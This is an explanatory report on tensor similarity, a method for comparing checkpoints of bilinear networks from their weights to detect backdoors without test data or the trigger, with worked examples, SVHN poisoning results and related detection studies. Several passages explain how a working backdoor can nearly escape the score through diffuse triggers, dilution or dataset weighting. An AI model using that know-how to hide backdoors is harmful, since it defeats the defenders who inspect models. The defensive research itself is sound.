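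G = (1, 2) · 2P · (2, 1)ᵀ = 2(1·1 + 2·2) = 10

The comparisons of A with itself and of B with itself also give 10, so the score is 10/√(10·10) = 1.

In the cancellation example, comparing the two opposite models gives 199 from E₁ and −201 from E₂, which add up to −2. Comparing each model with itself gives 201 and −199, which add up to 2. The score is therefore −2/2 = −1. Without E₂, the score would be 199/201, and the models would look nearly identical.

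The recursion's running time grows in proportion to the depth and to the cube of the layer width h, since each matrix multiplication takes about h³ steps. Reusing L_A G and R_A G reduces the work to eight matrix multiplications per layer. For the three-layer network of width 100, that comes to about 24 million scalar multiplications, or 72 million for all three inner products in the score. The full tensor would have 10¹⁸ entries across its 100 outputs. The ranking method of Dooms and colleagues takes about h⁴ steps per layer because it multiplies out each layer's own tensor, a step that tensor similarity avoids.

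The score depends on the global tensor, so changes in neighbouring layers that cancel each other out in step 2 don't affect it. Small changes that build up across layers become easier to see. In the earlier two-layer example, where every matrix cosine was about 0.99995, tensor similarity is 0.991, nearly 180 times as far below 1. The score is still high because the other 99 outputs haven't changed. The slice for the affected output alone scores exactly 1, because its function has grown without changing shape.

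### What changes with depth

For a single bilinear layer, the symmetrised tensor and the function determine each other. The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks because the recursion symmetrises each layer separately. A two-layer network's global tensor has four input indices. These can be put in any of 24 orders without changing the output, because all four refer to copies of the same input. Symmetrising each layer averages over only eight of these orders. It can swap the two indices within either pair and swap the pairs themselves, but it can't move a single index from one pair to the other. With three layers, it covers 128 of 40,320 orders.

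Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. Averaging over all the orderings would destroy the tree structure and require the full tensor, which is too large to compute. The two small examples below, derived for this report from equations 10 to 14 of their paper, show the consequences.

Take two networks with two inputs and two bilinear layers each. The first layer of network A computes x₁² and x₂², and its second layer multiplies them. The first layer of network B computes x₁x₂, and its second layer squares it. The two networks compute the same function:

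(x₁²)(x₂²) = (x₁x₂)²

After the first layer, G holds the inner products of x₁² and x₂² with x₁x₂. The slice for x₁² is nonzero only in the top left corner, and the slice for x₂² only in the bottom right. The slice for x₁x₂ is zero in both places, so both inner products are 0, and so is everything the second layer computes from them. Comparing each network with itself gives 4 and 2, so the score is 0/√(4·2) = 0. In the global tensors, A's nonzero entries are at positions 1122 and 2211, and B's are at 1212, 1221, 2112 and 2121. Averaging over all 24 orderings would spread both evenly over the same six positions and give a score of 1.

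The same gap can produce a false similarity. Suppose that the first layer of each network computes x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, and that the second layers compute

y = 10(x₁²)(x₂²) − 10(x₁x₂)² + (x₁²)² = x₁⁴

y = 10(x₁²)(x₂²) − 10(x₁x₂)² − (x₁²)² = −x₁⁴

The first two terms cancel on every input, so the networks are exact opposites. But the recursion treats those terms as unrelated and counts both as shared structure. It gives 592 for the inner product of the two networks and 608 for each network with itself, so the score is 592/608, or about 0.974. Replacing 10 with 100 raises the score to 0.9997. This is the same cancellation problem as in the single layer, but here symmetrising each layer does not remove it.

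A score of exactly 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to a positive scale, because proportional tensors give proportional outputs whether or not the symmetrisation was complete. A low score does not prove that the functions differ, nor does a score slightly below 1 prove that they are alike. Any further training changes the weights a little, so an investigator comparing checkpoints will almost never see exactly 1.

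The false difference should be rare between checkpoints of one training run, because fine-tuning would have to replace one way of computing a function with another. The false similarity is harder to rule out because the two opposite networks differ in only one weight. But it requires large terms that cancel across layers, and there is no evidence on how often trained networks contain them. Neither error can occur in the poisoned digit classifier, because it has only one bilinear layer.

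Tensor similarity's developers have described the recursive computation as "a very tight approximation". It is exact for one bilinear layer, but it is not a tight approximation for every deeper network. The recursion gives 0 in the first example, where full symmetrisation gives 1, and 0.974 in the second, where full symmetrisation gives −1. It may still be a tight approximation for the networks that ordinary training produces. This could be tested directly on small networks. With two layers and eight inputs, the global tensor has only 4,096 numbers for each output, so a computer could average it over all 24 orderings and compare the exact score with the recursive one.

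## Why does the comparison need neither test data nor the trigger?

The comparison needs no test data because the average agreement of two bilinear networks over all random inputs can be computed from their weights. It needs no trigger because random inputs vary in every direction, including the one the attacker chose. But because the comparison averages over all inputs, a working backdoor may barely change the result.

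### An average that nobody has to sample

Suppose that each entry of the input x is an independent random number from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Feed x to two networks f and g, multiply their outputs, and write E[f(x)g(x)] for the average of this product over all such inputs. If f(x) = xᵀSx and g(x) = xᵀTx, where S and T are symmetrised slices, then

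E[f(x)g(x)] = 2·tr(ST) + tr(S)·tr(T)

tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right side contains only weights, even though the left side describes how the networks behave on infinitely many inputs.

To derive the identity, write out both functions as sums:

E[f(x)g(x)] = Σ_ijkl S_ij T_kl E[x_i x_j x_k x_l]

The only unknown is the average of a product of four Gaussian numbers. Leon Isserlis worked this out in 1916, and Munthe-Kaas, Verdier and Vilmart (2025), in *A short proof of Isserlis' theorem*, give a modern proof. The average is a sum over the three ways to split four items into pairs:

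E[x_i x_j x_k x_l] = E[x_i x_j]E[x_k x_l] + E[x_i x_k]E[x_j x_l] + E[x_i x_l]E[x_j x_k]

For independent entries with variance 1, E[x_i x_j] is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first pairing therefore keeps only the terms with i = j and k = l, which add up to tr(S)·tr(T). The second pairing leaves Σ S_ij T_ij, and the third leaves Σ S_ij T_ji. Both sums equal tr(ST) because T is symmetric.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove the general version, for networks whose terms each multiply n inputs:

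E[f(x)g(x)] = Σ_m c(n,m) ⟨τᵐA, τᵐB⟩, where c(n,m) = [C(n,2m)·(2m−1)!!]²·(n−2m)!

In this formula, A and B are the fully symmetrised tensors, and m counts the pairs formed inside each tensor. The operation τ sums over one pair, as the trace does for a matrix. C(n,2m) is the number of ways to choose 2m items from n, and !! is the product of the odd numbers up to the one given, with (−1)!! = 1. For n = 2, the coefficient is 2 when m = 0 and 1 when m = 1, which gives the identity above. For a network with several outputs, the formula is summed over the outputs.

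Dividing the average product by the square roots of E[f(x)²] and E[g(x)²] turns it into a cosine. This Gaussian similarity differs slightly from the previous section's score. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity with the full Gaussian average, but the previous section's recursion yields 2·tr(ST) and leaves out tr(S)·tr(T). The omitted term is the product of the average outputs of f and g, and 2·tr(ST) is the covariance of the two outputs. For a single output without the constant input, the recursion's score is therefore the ordinary correlation between f(x) and g(x) over random inputs. Both scores can be computed from the weights alone, and for one layer the omitted term is easy to add because tr(S_k) = Σ_h D_kh(l_h·r_h).

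The gap widens with more layers. The full Gaussian average depends only on what the networks output, so it gives the right answers, 1 and −1, for the two-layer examples that the recursion scored 0 and 0.974. Calculating it exactly requires the fully symmetrised tensor, which is usually too large. An investigator can instead estimate it by running both networks on random inputs, but rare, large inputs dominate the average. Measuring E[f(x)²] to within 1% takes about 107,000 random inputs for f = x₁² and 1.8 million for f = x₁⁴. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs, which is why Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer a formula.

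### A backdoor in a pixel that clean images never use

A toy example shows why the investigator doesn't have to guess the trigger. Suppose a network scores one class by x₁², and poisoned fine-tuning changes the score to x₁² + b·x₃². The trigger is a bright value of x₃, a corner pixel that is zero in every clean image. Even if b is 1,000, the two checkpoints give identical outputs on any clean test set.

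The slices are diagonal matrices, with diagonals (1, 0, 0) for S and (1, 0, b) for T. The identity gives

- E[f(x)g(x)] = 2·1 + 1·(1 + b) = 3 + b
- E[f(x)²] = 2·1 + 1·1 = 3
- E[g(x)²] = 2(1 + b²) + (1 + b)² = 3 + 2b + 3b²

and so the Gaussian similarity is

(3 + b) / √(3(3 + 2b + 3b²))

The score is 0.816 for b = 1. Calculating it does not require knowing that x₃ is special. The backdoor lowers the score because random inputs have nonzero values of x₃.

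The same is true of any other quadratic change. The average squared difference between the two outputs is

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = 2‖S − T‖² + (tr(S − T))²

which is zero only if S and T are equal. In the toy example, it is 3b². A single bilinear layer therefore cannot contain a backdoor that leaves the Gaussian average completely untouched.

The random inputs may never include the trigger. For example, the trigger could be a patch of 100 pixels that are all 0 in clean images and all 1 when the trigger is present. Let v be the vector with 1/10 at each of those pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let the backdoor term be b(v·x)². The patch gives v·x = 10. On random inputs, v·x follows a standard normal distribution, and its absolute value exceeds 10 less than once in 10²² draws. The comparison still detects the backdoor because the quadratic term responds a little to every input that slightly resembles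 the patch.

### How a working backdoor can almost disappear

The similarity score depends on how much the weights change, but the attack depends on how strongly the trigger activates that change. In the toy example, b = 0.1 gives a Gaussian similarity of 0.996. With the 100-pixel patch, the same b adds 0.1·10² = 10 to the class score, easily enough to outweigh a clean score of about 1.

A single-pixel trigger with value 1 would need b = 10 to have the same effect, and the similarity would fall to 0.418. A large trigger can thus be harder to detect with this comparison than a small one, because each of its pixels needs only a small weight.

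The rest of the network also dilutes the change. If a classifier has ten outputs, each the square of a different pixel, and only one gains a backdoor with b = 1, the similarity is 0.957 for the whole network and 0.816 for the affected slice. Comparing the slices separately avoids this dilution but gives the investigator more scores to interpret.

Dilution can happen within a slice too. Suppose the clean score is x₁² + … + x₁₀₀² and the backdoor adds x₁₀₁². The Gaussian similarity is 0.9999. Without the product of average outputs, it is 0.995, about fifty times as far below 1. Both functions are always positive and have large averages, so including that product raises their similarity even where they differ. The recursion omits the product, and including it would have made this kind of backdoor harder to detect.

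Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give ruling out backdoors as one reason to want a measure that doesn't depend on data. A score below 1 cannot rule out a backdoor, because a score of 0.996 could come from a working backdoor or from another hour of harmless training.

### Do differences on random inputs matter?

In an online discussion of the method, one reader objected that random inputs don't resemble the inputs a model is used on. For a language model, much of the measured difference could come from how the two versions respond to random strings, which the reader called a fundamentally hard problem. Gaussian inputs are even further from real text than random strings, because any string consists of tokens from a fixed list and a vector of Gaussian numbers matches none of them. For an image classifier, a Gaussian input looks like static.

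One of the developers replied that sensitivity to behaviour on random strings is an advantage, and that anyone who disagrees can change how the inputs are weighted, for example to match the covariance of a dataset. The first point is convincing for backdoors, because their triggers lie outside ordinary data by design. But this sensitivity is an advantage only if harmless training doesn't cause equally large differences on strange inputs.

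A single training run offers some protection against this. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it receive no gradient, so only weight decay changes them. Any other change to those weights is a sign that some training image had a nonzero value at that pixel. But the later layers process input from all pixels, so adjusting them to fit clean images also changes the network's response to the unused pixel.

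The edge-pixel weakness that Pearce and colleagues exploited supports both sides, since it was an accident of training but caused real errors. They also found that adding Gaussian noise to the training images reduced such accidents and gave the networks cleaner, more digit-like patterns. Even noise with a length of 1, compared with about 0.3 for an average digit, left the digits recognisable, though heavily distorted. A developer who trains this way should have fewer meaningless differences to sift through, although nobody has tested whether this makes backdoors easier to find.

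Adding the same function to all ten class scores changes the tensor but doesn't change the network's probabilities on any input, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. Subtracting the average slice from every slice before the comparison removes the shared function.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well the weight-based score predicts agreement on other kinds of input. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions and five random seeds, and compared pairs of checkpoints by their weights and by their outputs. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight distributions, including uniform, two-peaked and correlated inputs. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10, so that number was almost never the answer and many weights had little effect on the result.

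This exception is the case closest to a backdoor. When one of the inputs never varies in the data, the weights and the outputs can lead to different conclusions, and someone looking for a trigger wants to see that difference. The test used only four inputs, so it does little to answer the objection for images or text. The networks also did poorly on six of the distributions, with accuracy of about 50% or less, because a bilinear layer without a constant input gives the same output for x and −x.

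### What noise reveals in other networks

Research on image classifiers suggests that random inputs can provide evidence of a backdoor. In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (2020), Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to images and measured the share that a network classified with high confidence. As the noise increased, this share rose quickly towards 1 for backdoored networks and slowly for clean ones. The backdoored networks tended to assign the noisy images to the attacker's target class.

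The toy backdoor behaves similarly. Adding noise of variance σ² to the input raises the clean score by σ² on average and the backdoored score by (1 + b)σ². A linear approximation would give no average change in either score, because the noise averages to zero. Erichson and colleagues also concluded that the sink is a purely nonlinear effect.

A newer method, from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), uses random vectors instead of images. It feeds them into a classifier's head, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into class scores. The researchers reasoned that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the network assigns to the target class, so random vectors land there unusually often. Without any data or an earlier checkpoint, the method flagged 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and 2.11% of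 426 clean ones.

The type of noise mattered, however. Yu and colleagues used uniform noise for most networks whose features cannot be negative and Gaussian noise for the others, and they used 570 models already known to be clean or backdoored to set the details. Some earlier detectors that also start from noise did badly on a smaller version of the benchmark. DF-TND found only 7% of the backdoored models, and BARBIE found 88% but also flagged 59% of the clean ones.

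Weaker poisoning was also harder to detect. In a separate test on three sizes of ResNet, a common image classifier, Yu and colleagues' method caught all 48 models whose training data was 10% poisoned, but only 43 of the 48 whose data was 1% poisoned. This agrees with the toy example, though the method measures something other than tensor similarity.

The evidence for text is weaker. *FNF* (2026) describes a method for recognising language models with a common origin by comparing groups of neurons that are active together. The method still found matching groups when the prompts were random tokens, provided each prompt was long enough. A language model's response to meaningless input therefore contains stable information about the model, but this result doesn't show whether that information would reveal a backdoor.

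### Choosing which inputs count

Isserlis's theorem holds for Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix Σ, whose entries record how much each input varies and how pairs of inputs vary together. The identity becomes

E[f(x)g(x)] = 2·tr(SΣTΣ) + tr(SΣ)·tr(TΣ)

An investigator can therefore measure Σ on a clean dataset and start the recursion with G = Σ instead of the identity matrix, which gives more weight to the directions in which real inputs vary. The comparison then needs some clean data, but still no trigger.

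With this choice, the comparison can't detect the toy backdoor. Pixel x₃ is zero in all clean data, so its variance is zero, the backdoor term drops out, and the similarity is exactly 1 for every b. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a positive-definite weighting, which gives every direction positive weight. A tiny weight meets this requirement but hardly helps detect the backdoor. If x₃ has variance 0.01, a backdoor with b = 1 counts like one with b = 0.01, and the similarity is 0.99996.

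Dataset weighting works better against a trigger that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. Suppose x₄ and x₅ both vary in clean images, with mean 0 and variance 1, but are never nonzero in the same image. A backdoor term x₄x₅ is then zero on all clean data. A Gaussian distribution with the same covariance still produces inputs in which both are nonzero, because a covariance matrix contains only averages over pairs of features, which cannot rule out the two occurring together.

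The table compares the two backdoors under four weightings. The clean score is x₁², b is 1, and x₁ has variance 1 throughout.

| Inputs that count | Backdoor term x₃² (unused pixel) | Backdoor term x₄x₅ (unused combination) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian, all directions equal | 0.816 | 0.866 |
| Gaussian, covariance of clean data | 1 | 0.866 |
| Gaussian, variance of x₃ raised to 10 | 0.418 | 0.866 |

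The last row gives extra weight to directions that clean data leave unused, which is the opposite of what the developer suggested. This makes even the weak backdoor with b = 0.1 visible, lowering its similarity from 0.996 to 0.816. But it also magnifies the side effects of harmless training in those directions, so it may produce more false alarms.

In text, the choice of weighting matters most for rare words. If each token has its own input, which is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, then the input's average squared value is the token's frequency. Weighting by these averages gives almost no weight to a trigger token that appears once in a million words, while equal weighting treats it like any other token. A trigger made of common words in an odd combination would lose much less weight.

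An investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of these cases applies. Equal weighting is the safer default because it doesn't favour any direction, and the dataset-weighted score can be a useful second measurement. If only the equally weighted score falls, the change probably lies in directions that clean data rarely use. That could mean a trigger or a harmless side effect. To judge which is more likely, the investigator would need to see how far both scores fall after clean fine-tuning.

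## What happened when the method was tried on a poisoned digit classifier?

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity on a backdoor they had planted in a small image classifier. Without using the trigger or any images, the method separated the checkpoints saved before the poisoning from those saved afterwards, and more clearly than matrix comparison did. But the team gave no score for harmless fine-tuning of the same network, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the backdoor.

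### The classifier and its backdoor

The images came from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a dataset of more than 600,000 digits cropped from Google Street View. The team used about 73,000 of them for training and 26,000 for validation, all in greyscale. A linear model can't solve SVHN, but a fairly small network does reasonably well on it.

The classifier had five weight matrices. An embedding turned the pixels into 128 numbers, and L and R each turned those into 256 hidden values. D turned the products back into 128 numbers, and an unembedding turned those into the ten class scores. At SVHN's usual size of 32 by 32 pixels, the classifier would have about 230,000 weights, and its symmetrised global tensor would have about 5.2 million distinct entries.

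After the classifier had learned the clean task, the team continued training it on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and were labeled 9, whatever digit they showed. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing. The only sign of the poisoning on clean data was a drop in accuracy at the first checkpoint after the poisoning began.

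In some ways this was an easy backdoor to detect. A small trigger needs larger weights than one spread across the whole image, as the toy examples in the previous section showed. The amount of poisoned data was also high, and Yu and colleagues found in their tests that more poison made backdoors easier to detect. The diamond was also in a part of the image that clean data uses, since the corners of street photographs vary in brightness.

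### Reading a similarity map

The team compared every checkpoint with every other and plotted the results as a similarity map, a grid with one row and one column for each checkpoint in training order. The colour of each cell shows how similar the two checkpoints are. The similarity along the diagonal is always 1 because each checkpoint there is compared with itself.

An abrupt change in the network splits the map into square blocks along the diagonal. Checkpoints within a block resemble each other but not those in other blocks. If the network changes gradually, the colour fades with distance from the diagonal, without a sharp edge. In the team's map of outputs on poisoned images, the first checkpoint resembles only itself because its weights are still random. A block of clean trained checkpoints follows, then a block of poisoned ones.

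The separation score, Δ, reduces a map to one number:

Δ = average similarity within the two sides − average similarity across them

For example, suppose that an investigator has four checkpoints, and that the poisoning began between C2 and C3:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| C2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| C3 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.94 |
| C4 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1 |

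If we exclude the diagonal, the pairs on the same side of the poisoning score 0.96 and 0.94, an average of 0.95. The four pairs with one from before the poisoning and one from after it score 0.72, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.70, an average of 0.71. Δ is therefore 0.95 − 0.71 = 0.24.

This calculation requires knowing when the poisoning began. An investigator who doesn't know can try dividing the checkpoints at every possible point. In the example, dividing after C1 gives a Δ of 0.01 and dividing after C3 gives 0.03, so the right division stands out. But the largest of many scores tends to be high even without poisoning, so the investigator would have to run the same search on clean training runs to know how high a score is normal.

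Δ also depends on which checkpoints are included. If the example included an untrained checkpoint with a similarity of 0 to all the others, Δ would fall from 0.24 to almost 0, because the untrained checkpoint would lower both averages. Gradual change can instead raise Δ. If there are ten checkpoints on each side of the division and similarity falls by 0.02 for every step between two checkpoints, Δ is 0.13 even though nothing abrupt has happened. Distinguishing this gradual change from an abrupt one requires looking at the map as well as Δ.

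### The scores

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues report these scores for the poisoned classifier:

| What they compared | What the comparison requires | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | Clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on poisoned images | The trigger | 0.62 |
| Weight matrices | Weights | 0.15 |
| Global tensor | Weights | 0.24 |
| Slice of the tensor for class 9 | Weights and the attacker's target class | 0.43 |

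Outputs on poisoned images gave the clearest separation, but making those images requires the trigger. Outputs on clean images barely changed. Of the two methods that need only weights, tensor similarity had a Δ 1.6 times that of matrix comparison.

A larger Δ does not always mean better detection, because some measures vary more than others during ordinary training. Suppose clean fine-tuning gave a Δ of 0.02 for the matrices and 0.12 for the tensor. The poisoned network's matrix score would then be 7.5 times the normal level and its tensor score only twice, so matrix comparison would be the better detector. The real figures for clean fine-tuning could equally favour the tensor. Without them, nobody can set a threshold above which Δ indicates a backdoor, and the team does not propose one.

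The developers make modest claims about this comparison. In an online account of the work, they call matrix comparison "not a bad baseline" for the backdoor and treat the experiment partly as a check that their code worked. They put more weight on later experiments, in which matrix comparison showed almost no difference between checkpoints.

### Which class changed?

The highest score without the trigger, 0.43, came from comparing only the slice for class 9. The developers admit that choosing this slice would be cheating, because a defender wouldn't know that the attacker's target was 9. They propose attribution instead, tracing the change in the whole tensor back to the parameters responsible. They expect attribution to point mostly to class 9 in this network. The slice for class 4 had changed too, perhaps because a 4 looks like a 9. The developers acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate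 detection more thoroughly than attribution.

With only ten classes, a defender can simply score them all. The diagonal of the final Gram matrix G already contains the inner product for each slice, so the similarity of slice k is

sim_k = G_AB[k,k] / √(G_AA[k,k] · G_BB[k,k])

where G_AB comes from comparing networks A and B, and G_AA and G_BB from comparing each network with itself. The ten scores therefore take no more computation than the global one. The drawback is a higher risk of false alarms, because the most changed of ten slices will look unusual even after harmless training. This risk would be greater in a language model, which has a slice for every token in its vocabulary.

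The published scores also suggest that the change was not confined to class 9. The global similarity is roughly an average of the slice similarities, weighted toward slices with larger entries. If all ten slices had equal weight, a global Δ of 0.24 and a class 9 Δ of 0.43 would imply an average Δ of about 0.22 for the other nine. Those nine could have had no separation only if class 9 had more than half of the total weight.

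The backdoor may explain part of this wider change. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so training can make the diamond produce a 9 by raising the score for 9 or lowering the others. But the extra training could also have caused the wider change, even without any poison.

A defender who correctly identifies the target class still doesn't know what the trigger is. The method's developers say it shows where two networks differ but not what the difference is. To find out, the defender could subtract the clean slice for 9 from the poisoned one and split the result into eigenvectors, as Pearce and colleagues did with whole slices. If the backdoor accounts for most of the difference, one of the eigenvectors might look like the diamond.

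### Harmless changes leave blocks too

The team's other experiment on SVHN gives some idea of how ordinary training changes the tensor. They trained the same kind of classifier on the digits 0 to 4, then added 5 to 9 one at a time. Later they removed 9 and put it back. In a control stage, they continued training on the same data. Each stage lasted 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and ended with a validation accuracy of 83% to 85%.

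A network that is no longer trained on a digit can lose the ability to recognise it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This was clear in the slice for class 9, where the checkpoints from before 9 was introduced resembled those from after it was removed, and both groups had a similarity near 0 to the checkpoints trained with 9. The global tensor also separated the stages with and without 9. Matrix comparison showed a much weaker pattern, as did CKA (centred kernel alignment), which here compared how the checkpoints' outputs grouped the same inputs.

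The control stage is the best evidence that the backdoor result was not just a product of further training. In the slice for 9, its checkpoints stayed in the same group as those from the stage that introduced 9. Continued training on unchanged data therefore seems to leave this part of the tensor mostly unchanged, and is unlikely by itself to produce a Δ as high as 0.43 for class 9.

But the control stage does not match a defender's situation. People fine-tune a model to teach it something new, and the forgetting experiment shows that harmless new learning also produces blocks. Each digit's slice had blocks that matched the stages when the training data included that digit. Learning to read the digit 7 and learning to answer 9 when a diamond appears both change the function, so a defender who saw only a map could not tell which had happened.

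A better control would be the clean classifier fine-tuned for the same number of steps on images without the diamond. Another would be the clean classifier trained to do something harmless that depends on a small image feature, such as correctly reading digits with a smudge in the corner. Comparing the backdoored network's Δ with the Δ of each control would show how much of the 0.24 came from further training and how much from learning any new feature.

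*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much comparison with clean models can matter. The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly a language model's weight difference acts on it, in the hope that the trigger's tokens will rank highest. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model produced scores with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw measurement had nothing to do with any backdoor. In three test cases, the raw scores never put a trigger token first. Standardising each token's score against a set of clean fine-tunes put a trigger token first in all three.

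Khilar also set a detection threshold, equal to the highest score among held-out clean models. In one test, two of six clean models exceeded it by about 5% because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed these false alarms. Khilar used a different measure and a different kind of network, so these results don't predict how tensor similarity would behave. But they show that a threshold can fail on clean models when the training recipe changes, and the SVHN experiment used only one recipe.

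### Recognising a change in another network

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether they could recognise a change learned by one network in another. They trained a second classifier from a different random start and on a different subset of SVHN, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten. They subtracted the earlier checkpoint's tensor from the later one's to get a difference tensor that represented learning to recognise 9, then compared it with each checkpoint of the forgetting experiment.

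The recursion can make this comparison without writing out the tensors, because inner products can be subtracted:

⟨A, B₂ − B₁⟩ = ⟨A, B₂⟩ − ⟨A, B₁⟩

Here A is a checkpoint from the forgetting experiment, and B₁ and B₂ are the second classifier before and after it learned 9. The similarity fell when the first network stopped training on 9 and recovered when training on 9 resumed, much as it had in the comparison with the network's own earlier checkpoints. Comparing matrices directly would be unreliable because the two networks started from different random weights.

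A defender could use the same idea to look for a suspected backdoor by planting that backdoor in their own network, computing the difference tensor, and comparing it with the suspect network's. This requires a good guess about the trigger, so it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown trigger. The comparison may be more useful for recognising harmless changes. If the suspect network changed in nearly the same way as a clean network fine-tuned for the same task, less of its change is left unexplained.

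### A change that training accuracy doesn't show

The team also tested their method on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. They trained a bilinear network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for validation, and trained the network for 100,000 steps.

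The tensor similarity map had three blocks, which corresponded to the random initial network, the memorising network and the final solution. The tensor kept changing as the network adjusted the frequencies of the waves it used to represent the numbers.

Grokking resembles a backdoor in that a network that has memorised the answers and one that has learned the rule can agree on every training pair but differ on other pairs. Grokking is easier to notice because the developer has validation pairs on which the improvement is obvious, while a defender has no such inputs for an unknown trigger. The experiment supports the claim that the tensor tracks the function, but it provides little evidence about how often harmless changes would cause false alarms.

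### Why did the tensor do better than the matrices?

The developers think the tensor did better in the backdoor experiment mainly because it leaves out the antisymmetric components, which never affect the output. This is plausible because when a hidden unit multiplies two perpendicular input patterns, half of the squared length of its unsymmetrised tensor is antisymmetric. Matrix comparison still includes the weights behind that half, which can make two checkpoints look more alike than their functions are.

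The team's strong weight decay should have shrunk some useless weights. With the standard formula and their settings, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to about a quarter of its size in one 20-epoch stage. But weight decay can't remove the antisymmetric part of a hidden unit without changing the useful part, because both come from the same rows of L and R.

Another possible reason is that small changes compound. The network has only one bilinear layer, but its global tensor is a product of six factors: L, R, D, the unembedding, and the embedding twice, because L and R both act on its output. If each factor had a cosine of 0.95 with its earlier version and the changes were unrelated, the cosine of the product could fall to about 0.95⁶, or 0.74. Compounding would magnify the effect of harmless fine-tuning as well as that of a backdoor, so a higher Δ from compounding alone would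 not make the tensor a better detector.

Leaving the term E₂ out of the recursion would distinguish between the two explanations, because it gives the cosine between the tensors without symmetrisation. If Δ then fell from 0.24 to around 0.15, the score of the matrices, symmetrisation would account for the tensor's advantage. If it stayed near 0.24, the advantage would come from multiplying the matrices together. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do not report this test. They also give only one Δ for each measure, so it is unclear whether the tensor's advantage would hold for another random start, trigger or dataset.

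### Follow-up since May 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the backdoor experiment since it was published in May 2026. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) discusses tensor similarity but does not use it, because the method doesn't apply to the standard transformers in that study. Truong points out that the similarity maps compare checkpoints along a single training run. Only the difference tensor carries a change from one run to another.

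Truong's own results suggest caution in comparing scores between runs. Truong took fifteen measurements of each checkpoint, such as statistics of its weights and internal activations, and used them to predict how the network would respond to a temporary increase in weight decay. Within a run, the measurements provided useful information beyond the loss and the overall size of the weights. Using them to match checkpoints from different runs improved the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo tests with shuffled measurements did at least as well. Tensor similarity was not one of the fifteen, so this is only indirect evidence, but a Δ that separates checkpoints well in one run may not provide a threshold for the next.

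Khilar tried something closer to tensor similarity in ordinary language models. The query and key matrices in a transformer's attention layers together determine how strongly one token attends to another, so Khilar compared their product instead of each matrix separately. The comparison didn't find the trigger, but Khilar later found a bug in how it handled token positions and now regards the idea as untested.

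## Which networks can be compared this way?

Tensor similarity works only on networks built entirely from additions and multiplications. Nearly all current language models also use exponentials, divisions or thresholds, so it doesn't yet work on ordinary open-weight models.

### Why only sums and products?

The global tensor lists the coefficients of a polynomial. If each of two consecutive layers computes a polynomial of its input, the two together also compute a polynomial, with a longer but still finite list of coefficients.

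This no longer holds if the network contains even one ReLU unit. ReLU is 0 for every negative input but not for positive ones, while a polynomial in one variable that is zero at infinitely many points is zero everywhere, so no polynomial can match ReLU exactly. Swish, a smoother function that many newer models use, is z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is not a polynomial either.

A standard transformer has such functions in several places. The layers between the attention steps usually contain ReLU, swish or a similar function. Attention uses softmax, which takes exponentials and divides them by their total, and normalisation layers divide by a square root. The rest of the network causes no problems, because embeddings are linear and residual connections only add a layer's input to its output. The final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, doesn't matter because the comparison can stop at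 the scores.

### The replacements

The table shows the standard parts beside the polynomial ones. Q contains a query vector for each token and K contains a key vector for each token, all of length d.

| Part | Standard transformer | Polynomial version |
|---|---|---|
| Layer between attention steps | SwiGLU: D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx) | Bilinear: D(Lx ⊙ Rx) |
| Attention pattern | softmax(QKᵀ/√d) | (Q₁K₁ᵀ) ⊙ (Q₂K₂ᵀ) |

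The first replacement only removes swish, but the second changes more. Standard attention multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, then uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Bilinear attention computes two sets of scores, from two sets of queries and keys, and multiplies them entry by entry.

Suppose a token has scores of 2, 1 and −1 for three other tokens. Softmax gives those tokens weights of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If both patterns in bilinear attention have these scores, the weights are 4, 1 and 1. These weights don't add up to 1, and the token with a score of −1 counts as much as the one with a score of 1. When the two patterns differ, a weight can be negative.

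Bilinear attention also has a weight symmetry, because exchanging its two patterns changes the matrices but not the function. Exchanging them doesn't affect tensor similarity, and neither does swapping L and R.

Each attention layer multiplies five copies of its input: a query and a key for each of the two patterns, and the value vector. Its output is therefore a polynomial of degree 5, and two stacked layers give degree 25. With 256 numbers per token, a tensor with 25 input indices would have about 10⁶⁰ entries for each output, so the comparison must use the layer-by-layer recursion, whose guarantees weaken with depth.

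### A small language model

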